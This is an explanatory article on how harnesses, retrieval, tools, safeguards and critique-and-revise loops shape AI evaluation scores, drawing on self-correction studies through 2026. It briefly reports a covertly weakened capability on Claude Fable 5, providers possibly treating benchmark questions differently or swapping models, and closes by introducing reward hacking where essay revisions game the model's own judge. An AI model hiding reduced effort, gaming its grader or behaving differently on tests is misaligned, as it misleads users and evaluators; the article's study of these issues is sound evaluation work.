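# How self-critique, retrieval and tools change what an evaluation of an AI system measures

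## What an AI product adds to its model, and what an evaluator can see

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude Code or a shop's customer-service assistant combine a language model with a lot of ordinary software that writes part of the model's input, fetches documents, runs other programs, checks the output and sometimes prompts the model to try again. An evaluation tests how capable, reliable or safe an AI system is, usually by scoring it on a set of tasks. In the classic form, an evaluator gives a model a question and marks its reply. When the surrounding software is also involved, the score depends on both the model and the software, and readers often can't tell how much each contributed.

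The *underlying model* is the trained language model without the software around it. That software is the *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold. The *pipeline* is the model and the harness together with any documents, tools and further model calls. The *deployed product* is the pipeline as users reach it, with the instructions, filters and settings active at the time. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write that the model proposes the next step, while the harness determines what input the model receives, which actions it can take, what carries over from one step to the next, and what happens after an error.

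### One request, from question to answer

In an invented example, a customer tells a rail company's chat assistant that Friday's train never ran and asks how much the refund will be.

The harness adds text to the customer's question before passing it to the model. It starts with a *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions about tone, company policy and the available tools. The customer normally can't see this prompt. The harness then does *retrieval*, searching the company's documents for passages about refunds and pasting the best two into the input. The input is now a page or more long, and the customer's question is one line of it.

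The model begins a *draft*. The policy passages support a full refund, but the input doesn't include the ticket price, so the model produces a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names a program and the values to give it (here, the booking database and the customer's reference number). As Guo and colleagues stress, the model only proposes this action, and the harness has to check the request, carry it out or refuse it, and handle any failure. Here the query succeeds, and the harness adds the *tool result* to the input, which shows that the ticket cost £84 and that a voucher covered £20 of that. The model reads this as more text and completes the draft, which promises £84 back on the customer's card.

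This loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result goes back to *ReAct* (2022), whose main question-answering experiments gave a model access to Wikipedia. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, summarizes the method. At each step, the model has a context that holds all the actions and observations so far. It writes a "thought", which is added to the context but changes nothing in the outside world. It then writes an action, such as a search, a lookup or a command to finish with an answer. The harness runs the action and adds the resulting observation to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action. The context doesn't necessarily improve, because a bad search result or a mistaken thought also stays in it, and later steps build on the error unless something corrects it.

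In the rail example, the harness now calls the model a second time, with the draft, the policy passages and an instruction to look for mistakes. The model returns a *critique*, which is that the policy requires vouchers to be refunded as vouchers. A third call produces the *revision*, which refunds £64 to the card and £20 as a new voucher. This process of drafting, criticising and rewriting is a *critique-and-revise loop*, and it can run once or many times. Researchers call it *intrinsic self-correction* if the same model does every step and receives no outside information about whether the answer is right. The rail assistant does receive *outside signals*, meaning information from beyond the model that bears on correctness, from the policy text and the database entry. Many pipelines also have a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects a draft. It may be another model call or a three-line program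 that checks whether 64 and 20 add up to 84.

The last component is a *safeguard*, which is a filter, classifier or rule outside the underlying model that can block or alter what goes in or out. The rail company's safeguard scans the reply for card numbers and finds none, so the customer sees the two-sentence reply.

Safeguards in real products can go further and change which model answers. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes them as smaller automated AI systems. When one of them fires in the Claude apps, a less capable model answers by default, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web search results and files, so content that the user never typed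 or opened can trigger the switch. OpenAI also applies additional checks to some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and may offer the user a faster model that is worse at complex requests. A tester who picks a model from a menu therefore can't assume that it wrote every answer.

### Undisclosed, hidden and changing

Someone testing the rail assistant from outside doesn't know what the system prompt contains, doesn't see the £84 draft, and can't be sure the assistant will be the same next week. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

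An evaluator may see little of a product's configuration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents (products that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision) as of the end of 2025. It classes 23 as fully closed; the developers of the other seven had published the framework or harness. Readers can easily take a partial disclosure to cover more than it does. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for its Claude apps, but for current models its *System prompts* gives only the version used in some chats with web search turned off. Changes to the apps' prompt don't apply to the company's API, through which other developers' programs send requests to the model.

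An API doesn't show an evaluator the underlying model directly either. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting providers that swap models, notes that honest providers change the randomness of the output, repetition penalties and default system prompts without documenting the changes. A dishonest provider could bill for a large model and serve a smaller one. It could also recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, which is one reason *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives for why such substitution is hard to detect from outputs alone.

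Even an evaluator who knew the full configuration would not see the steps of a particular run. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and the companies mostly withhold that text. OpenAI started doing so with its o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison called this a big step backwards for people who build on these models and need to know how a prompt led to an answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return an empty field by default. Customers still pay for every hidden token (the word fragments in which models read and write), so the bill gives some idea of how much reasoning took place, but not of its content. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found that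 ten provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use.

A restriction on a model can be public while its effect on any single answer is hidden, as in a case from June 2026. Anthropic had written in the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, its public safety document, that the model would give weakened help with some cutting-edge AI development work and that users would not see this happening. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that after a day of protest it promised to make the intervention visible. A researcher who tested the model on that kind of work in the meantime would have recorded a low score with no sign of the cause.

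An AI product can also change over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect this. Before a model emits a token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply from one day to the next. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, and the researchers had no confirmed record of changes to check against. Of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of those said that it makes changes regularly. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change. Of the 37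 flags, 34 concerned models with published weights, where a user might reasonably expect the most stability.

That method monitors the API, but a product can change while the API stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it did tell users about. A bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

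### What a tester learns from each kind of access

A tester who sees only final outputs can run an *end-to-end evaluation*, which scores what the whole pipeline produces or does. For the rail assistant, that means counting how often the refund is right. The result is evidence about the actual system, though weaker than it could be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because repeated queries show how the system would behave in practice. That holds only for the version and channel tested. The tester also can't tell whether a wrong refund came from a missing policy passage, a failed database query or a critique that led the model to change a correct figure.

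A *trace* is the record of a run's intermediate steps, including drafts, critiques, tool calls and tool results. With traces, the tester can see the £84 draft and the critique that caught it. The tester can also see steps that do nothing. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, answer 1,319 school mathematics problems and then review its own answers. It got 533 right both before and after the review. The score would also have stayed the same if the model had fixed some answers and spoiled as many others, but the records show that the review kept all 1,301 readable answers. In 432 of those cases, the model gave no explicit verdict and the harness kept the answer by default.

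A trace records only the run that happened, so it can't show how the system would have performed without one of its parts. To find out whether the rail assistant needs its critique step, an evaluator has to remove the step and run the same questions again. Removing or replacing one part while holding everything else fixed is called an *ablation*, and it requires control over the parts. Anthropic used this method in the Claude Code investigation. It had tested the new length limit for several weeks and seen no regression. It then removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, and found one evaluation on which performance dropped by 3%. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have run that experiment.

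*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out the usual categories of auditor access: black-box (sending queries and reading outputs), white-box (inspecting the model's weights and internal activity) and outside-the-box (documentation, code, deployment details and the developer's own test results). Control over the pipeline is a separate matter. Anyone can build a harness around an API and vary it freely without seeing the model's weights, and someone with a full copy of the weights may know nothing about the harness a particular company uses. When a system underperforms, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends using both logs and tests of single components.

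### One round of revision, in numbers

For a critique-and-revise loop it is possible to write down exactly what the final score conceals. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right, *f* the share of wrong drafts that the loop fixes, and *b* the share of right drafts that it spoils. A final answer is right either because the draft was right and survived, or because the draft was wrong and the loop repaired it:

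final accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives this with different names for the terms, and Zhang uses the same accounting. As an example, two invented systems each get 100 questions.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right drafts (*p*) | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong drafts fixed (*f*) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Right drafts spoiled (*b*) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 3 of 75 (4%) |
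| Right final answers | 72 | 72 |

An end-to-end evaluation reports a tie at 72%. Without the loop, A would score 60% and B 75%. System A has a weaker drafter and a useful loop, and system B has a stronger drafter whose loop does only damage. The formula has three unknowns and the evaluation supplies one number, so no amount of care with the final answers will separate these two systems, whereas a tester with the drafts could do it in an afternoon. (One caution: the drafts in a trace show what the model would score alone only if the loop doesn't affect the drafting. A model whose instructions mention a later review might draft differently.)

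The tie also depends on stopping after one round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds. If *f* and *b* stay constant, accuracy moves towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), and each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *f* − *b*. A second round would put A at 80.4% and B at 69.1%. With more rounds, A would approach 100% and B would approach zero, which is unlikely in any real system. The theory tracks the chance of success on one question. On a test of mixed difficulty, the mistakes that remain after the first round are probably the harder ones, so a constant *f* is optimistic.

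Real loops usually fix some answers and spoil others. In one run that Zhang reports, the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on the same school mathematics test. The loop corrected 381 of the 1,089 answers that were initially wrong, but it also spoiled 44 of the 230 that were right (19.1%).

The formula also shows why a loop helps a good model less. A loop raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* is larger than *pb*. If 95% of drafts are right and *f* is 30%, spoiling 1.6% of the right drafts cancels the benefit. Yang and colleagues saw this with GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model in 2024. Its loop fixed 23.9% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3.2% of the right ones, but accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

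The values of *f* and *b* depend on the harness as well as the model, because the harness includes the wording of the request to answer again. When Yang and colleagues replaced a neutral request with one that pressed Llama3-8B to look for errors, *f* rose from 44.9% to 47.9% and *b* from 8.3% to 22.3%. With 71% of first answers right, the formula gives a loss of about two points for the new wording, compared with a gain of seven for the neutral one.

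### Three questions for one score

People bring at least three questions to a number like 72%.

A developer choosing a model to build on wants to know which model is better, as does anyone who follows the field's progress. The drafts from systems A and B are 15 points apart, which their tied scores don't show.

A buyer, or a regulator examining a particular product, wants to know what that product will do. Neither needs to know where the 72% comes from, as long as the product tested is the one in use.

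Safety testers often have to ask how much someone could get out of a model, because a determined user may have better tools than the tester, more attempts and a different harness. Testers therefore have to consider pipelines that perhaps nobody has built yet.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about published scores for agents. People read the same score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the agent they would deploy, and the paper argues that only the last reading is well defined. An end-to-end score is also a poor guide to a question outside that list, which is how much could be got out of the model. System B, for example, scores 72% as sold, but its model scores 75% with the loop switched off.

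## Models that critique and revise their own answers

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a language model can improve an answer by rereading it. Few people doubt that a loop can help if it brings in new information by querying a database or running a test suite. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model drafts, criticises and rewrites the answer without any new information. If this works, it is a cheap way to improve any model's answers. Otherwise, a developer whose product reviews every draft is paying for extra model calls that make the answers worse, and an outside tester will probably attribute the decline to the model rather than the review step.

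### How the early gains shrank

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the critique-and-revise loop that much of the later work starts from. The feedback prompt includes examples of feedback that point to a particular phrase and name a change, and the rewrite prompt contains all the earlier drafts and feedback. The loop stops when the draft is good enough or after four rounds. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

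That average mixes different kinds of score. For dialogue, the score is the share of head-to-head comparisons that an output won, so GPT-4's rise from 25.4% to 74.6% is the margin by which the judge preferred revised replies to first drafts. On school mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded to its own work in 94% of the mathematics cases by saying that everything looked good. About 25% of its first answers were wrong, so it can have challenged at most a quarter of those. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than five points.

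*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined tests on which other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. In those tests, the harness compared each answer with the answer key and ended the revision loop as soon as the answer was right. Because the loop never revised a right answer, it couldn't make one wrong, so *b* in the revision formula was zero.

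When the answer key guided self-correction, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered the score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options on that test tend to look relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to push it towards one of them. On a sample of 200 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

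An answer key would help even a model that couldn't critique its answers, because the model gets another guess whenever it is wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two different random picks from the remaining four would correct half of the wrong answers, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5's revision loop corrected.

The gain from self-revision also depends on the quality of the first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and the loop raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. The original first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include every concept, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, a single draft reached 81.8%, and running the loop on it lowered the score to 75.1%. They also compared two methods that each used nine responses on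 GSM8K. A debate among three copies of a model scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2%. A loop that beats a single answer may therefore still be less accurate than a majority vote that uses a similar amount of computation.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same faults across much of the literature. Some self-correction loops used answer keys. Others started from drafts that a better prompt would have improved. For example, researchers asked a model to remove harmful content from text without having first told it to keep the text harmless. In the Self-Refine experiments on mathematics, code and dialogue, they found that the prompts for the first draft contained weak or even wrong instructions or examples. They recommend starting from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning drafts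 made with all the information and effort that the later correction step gets. By that standard, they found no major work that showed a prompted model successfully correcting itself on general tasks, except for tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check.

That conclusion was based on evidence up to May 2024, and "cannot" turned out to be too strong. Yang and colleagues asked the question again instead of asking for problems, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 81.3% to 84.0% on GSM8K, a test on which Huang and colleagues had seen a slight fall. They suggest that differences in prompts explain part of the disagreement. They also found that models differ in how readily they change their answers. On the same test, DeepSeek's 7B chat model kept 95.9% of its right answers and fixed only 5.6% of its wrong ones, while GLM4-9B kept 87.9% and fixed 19.0%.

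In the largest recent count, Zhang ran 82 combinations of open-weight models and tests in 2026, and one round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. The losses were most common on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Five wordings of the revision request all lowered the average BoolQ score of 11 models, though the neutral wording lowered it least. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong BoolQ answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. By contrast, Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points on a test of causal inference.

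Zhang tried to keep the fixes and avoid the damage by revising only the doubtful answers, and trained small classifiers to pick them out from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder on the causal test, revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

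### Five model columns and seven sets of tasks

By 2026 the useful question was where intrinsic self-correction helps. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected a second look to help. The task with the easiest answers to check is Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false", and must set every variable to true or false so that each clause holds.

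Harder reasoning questions came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 tasks, and were split into multiple-choice and open-answer sets. Expert-level multiple-choice questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The three word games were Wordle, Hangman and a version of Codenames in which the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys.

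For SAT and the games, the procedure had two steps. The model answered, and then a second prompt showed it the task and its answer and asked it to check the answer and keep or replace it. For BBEH and HLE there were three steps, with a separate critique between the answer and the revision. No step supplied an answer key, a tool or a human comment. (In Wordle, the model did see the game's usual feedback on earlier guesses, with or without self-correction.)

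The table gives each score before and after self-correction. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Tasks | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | "Gemini Pro" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT (%) | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answer (%) | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
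| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle (0 to 100) | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5* | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5* | 42.3 → 43.7 |
| Hangman (0 to 100) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

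The score rose in 31 of the 35 pairs, significantly in 19 of them. These results are much better than those Zhang found, though Stav and colleagues picked tasks that they thought would suit the method. Gains were unusually large on SAT, where Mistral Large nearly doubled its score and the only model with a small gain had almost no room to improve. On the BBEH multiple-choice set, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.8.

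The last column combines results from two models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced the SAT, BBEH and Codenames results. Google retired that preview during the experiment, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Hangman and Wordle. Each row still compares a model with itself, but the column can't show how one model's gains vary from task to task.

The study also left out any question that an API failed to answer. The published HLE percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro are consistent with a total of 161 questions, not the full set of 200. If the missing questions were harder than average, Gemini's score is too high relative to the other models' scores.

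### The answers behind an almost unchanged score

When Claude Haiku 4.5 revised its answers to 400 BBEH multiple-choice questions, 51 answers (12.75%) went from wrong to right and 53 (13.25%) went from right to wrong. Its score only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, even though more than a quarter of its answers had changed from right to wrong or back.

The revision formula uses shares of the right and wrong drafts, so these shares of all answers have to be converted. Haiku had 140 right drafts and changed 53 of them to wrong answers, so *b* is 37.9%. It had 260 wrong drafts and corrected 51, so *f* is 19.6%. The formula then gives an accuracy after revision of 0.35 × 0.621 + 0.65 × 0.196, or 34.5%. If the rates stayed the same, more rounds would move accuracy towards 34.1%, the level at which corrections and new errors cancel out. Haiku's drafts, at 35%, were already very close to that level. A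 model with the same two rates and 20% of its drafts right would have gained about eight points from one round of revision.

Haiku's record on three of the test sets shows how much the two rates can differ within one model.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts fixed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | 0 of 177 (0%) | 42 of 57 (74%) | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 53 of 140 (38%) | 51 of 260 (20%) | 35.0% → 34.5% |
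| HLE, multiple choice | 17 of 22 (77%) | 22 of 178 (12%) | 11.0% → 13.5% |

The strangest result is in the HLE row, where Haiku's score rose although the loop overturned 17 of its 22 right answers. After revision, Haiku was right on 23% of the questions it had first got right and 12% of those it had first got wrong. This looks more like answering again, with little influence from the first attempt, than like correction. The score rose because there were eight times as many wrong drafts as right ones. DeepSeek V3.1's gain on HLE, which is statistically significant, follows the same pattern, with 17 of its 27 right answers overturned.

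The prompts may be partly responsible. The BBEH critique prompt instructed the model to assume neither that the answer was right nor that it was wrong, and listed "No errors found" as a possible output. The HLE prompt instructed the model to find flaws and didn't list that option. HLE is also much harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

A model can revise most of its answers and still improve. In Codenames, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and improved significantly. But Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell. Stav and colleagues interpret Haiku's changes as revision for its own sake.

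### Why checkable tasks gain most

One of the SAT problems has 19 variables and 40 clauses. The model has to find a setting of the variables that makes every clause true, out of 524,288 possible settings. Checking a proposed setting requires only the information in the question and takes 40 short steps, each testing whether at least one part of a clause is true.

When a clause fails, such a check shows which variables to reconsider, which raises *f*. A right answer passes all 40 steps, so nothing prompts the model to change it, which keeps *b* low. The second effect may well matter more. Across the five columns, self-correction turned at most 2.1% of SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. A question about which film someone would enjoy has no comparable check, so the critique is another opinion from the same model.

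Tasks whose answers come in separate parts can have the same advantage. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of naming some politicians who were born in New York. Producing the list is one large task, but a model can check each name with a small, separate question.

Stav and colleagues looked for this pattern within BBEH. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 tasks on how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the task required. The average gain from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks with higher ratings (the rank correlation was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means identical rankings). The score on movie recommendation, which was rated near the bottom on both, fell by 4.3 points. The ratings are only two models' judgments, though the two sets agreed closely.

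Checkability doesn't fully explain the gains. The largest, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The raters placed these puzzles below the middle for checkability and at the top for reasoning. Perhaps a second attempt at a long deduction helps even when the first is hard to check.

The SAT comparison also has the kind of fairness problem that Kamoi and colleagues described. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no new facts about the task. This one adds no facts, but it does add a method. If the first prompt had included the same instruction, Mistral Large might have achieved some of its 30-point gain without revision. The study also didn't compare the loop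 with a vote among several independent answers, so the SAT result shows that a second pass helps but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

### What happens when the feedback is perfect

A self-correction loop can fail because of either the critique or the revision. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues identified the critique as the bottleneck, and reported wide agreement that models can improve their answers when given reliable feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's critique with feedback from a program that makes no mistakes.

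The tasks were pieces of writing with rules that a program can check, in three families of 480 cases each:

- **Exact length:** the text must have exactly the requested number of words, between 10 and 500, and must keep a few specified words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** specified words must appear in the text, fall at given positions or end given sentences.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep every sentence within length limits.

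Each of 19 models wrote a first draft, and the program listed every rule the draft broke. For length, it gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. The model then received its earlier drafts and the program's reports, and wrote a new version. The loop stopped at the first draft that satisfied every rule, or after eight revisions. The same program wrote the reports and checked for success, so no model could fail because of a wrong or incomplete critique. The loop never revised a successful draft, so *b* was zero, as in the experiments with answer keys.

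The average success rate over the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows exact-length results for eight of the models after different numbers of revisions.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 | Mean of the three families after 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
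| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 43.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 17.4% |

On exact length, all eight models score below 8% on their first drafts, so a test of single drafts would show little difference between them. After eight revisions, however, the highest and lowest scores are 98 points apart. Model size doesn't reliably predict the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did better than several much newer systems. The ranking also depends on the task. The larger Llama 3.1 70B beat Qwen3.7 Plus by 45 points on exact length but lost to it by 22.5 points on the lexical tasks.

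To test whether the successful models had succeeded only because their first drafts were easier to fix, Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models the same first drafts on 240 of the exact-length cases. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% and GLM in 12.9%. Over six such comparisons, which also paired Llama with Qwen3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, Llama led by between 42.5 and 77.1 points. The drafts were identical and the reports came from the same program, so the difference lay in how the models revised.

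In a further experiment on single edits, the researchers kept the text fixed and varied only the report's instruction on how many words to add or remove. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction about 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time, and in half of all cases it returned a text of exactly the same length. For the larger Qwen3 30B-A3B, the typical change was zero for every request between removing ten words and adding twenty.

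### Failed runs go round in circles

Many of the models that failed repeated their earlier drafts. At least one complete draft was identical to an earlier one in 84.8% of the failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of the failed lexical runs and 90.2% of the failed compositional runs. In each family, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the program had pointed out the same faults each time.

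Runs that had already repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers allowed for how far each draft still was from its target. Repetition may cause the later failures, or it may only be a sign that the model can't come up with anything else. To test whether the old dialogue kept models repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the current report from runs that had begun to repeat. On the exact-length task, Llama 3.1 8B then produced something new 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose only from 10.8% to 21.7%. GLM-4 9B's rose from 3.3% to 8.3%. On other tasks, the deletion sometimes made repetition more common.

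More revisions didn't help many runs either. The researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, and 12 succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

The harness still affects scores in this experiment. Given the same feedback, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 79.0% of the exact-length tasks with its own chat format and 47.7% with a plain-text format. The researchers also switched off the optional reasoning mode of the models they ran themselves, where the software allowed it, so the low Qwen3 scores probably understate what those models can do. The program checks only whether a text follows the rules, so a text with exactly 212 words can pass and still be bad.

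### Telling a bad critique from a bad revision

A loop fixes a wrong draft when the critique identifies the fault and the revision repairs it. Leaving aside lucky repairs, the share of wrong drafts it fixes, *f*, is roughly the product of the two success rates. Suppose one system identifies 90% of its errors and repairs 20% of those, while another identifies 20% and repairs 90% of those. Both fix 18% of their wrong drafts. If they also start from equally good drafts and spoil equally few right ones, their final scores are the same. Yet the first system needs a better reviser, and the second needs a better critic or an outside check. Even counting the answers that went from wrong to right can't distinguish the two systems, because the count gives only the product.

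In the 2026 SAT and BBEH experiments, the model wrote its own critiques, and the gains were largest where answers were easy to check. This suggests that models are limited by how well they can critique their answers. In the 2026 exact-feedback experiment, the critique was always perfect and many models still failed, which shows that the ability to revise is a separate limit. Given reliable feedback, some models can refine their work, but others mostly can't, even on tasks as simple as removing six words.

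The results don't combine into a full diagnosis of any one model, because the studies tested different models on different tasks. Exact feedback also helps more on some tasks than on others. Telling a model that its text is twelve words too long nearly gives it the solution, but a model told that its answer to a logic puzzle is wrong still has to do most of the reasoning.

The older experiment with answer keys comes closer to showing why revision fails, because it tested the same model on the same questions with and without the key. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% when it revised only the answers the key marked wrong, and 74.7% after two rounds of revision without the key. The model lost those 9.6 points because it didn't know which answers to keep and which to revise. Another 15.7% of the answers stayed wrong even with the key, because the model either couldn't find the mistake or couldn't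 fix it. Separating those two causes would take a third condition, in which someone shows the model where its reasoning went wrong.

### How far the strongest models have come

On writing tasks with exact feedback, the strongest models of mid-2026 can almost always revise their answers until they satisfy every rule. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so in at least 98.8% of cases in each family, but they needed several rounds. On exact length, a harness would have recorded 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol if it allowed one revision and 99.6% if it allowed eight. Other recent models did worse, with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus averaging between 69% and 76%.

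There is less evidence about whether the strongest models can judge their own work, since neither 2026 study tested this for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The nearest case is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which differed from Haiku mainly in how rarely it spoiled right answers. On the BBEH multiple-choice set, it changed only 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with Haiku's 38%, and fixed 25% of its wrong answers, compared with Haiku's 20%. On the harder HLE questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro still overturned 15 of its 55 right answers, for a net gain of two questions.

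Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may gain little from revising its answer because it already corrects itself while reasoning, before its first answer. If so, the model now does part of the critique and revision that the harness used to prompt, often in reasoning text that the provider withholds. Switching off the harness's loop would then no longer show how the model performs without self-correction.

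## Essay revision judged by the model that wrote it

An essay has no answer key, so a harness that revises essays usually uses a model to judge each draft. The revision loop therefore produces its own quality score, which a product can use to decide when to stop revising or show to customers as evidence that the revision worked. After several rounds of rewriting to raise that score, the score may no longer measure quality.

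Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, so we can infer little about today's systems from the size of the effect. The design is still useful because it compares the judge inside the refinement loop with two kinds of grader outside it.

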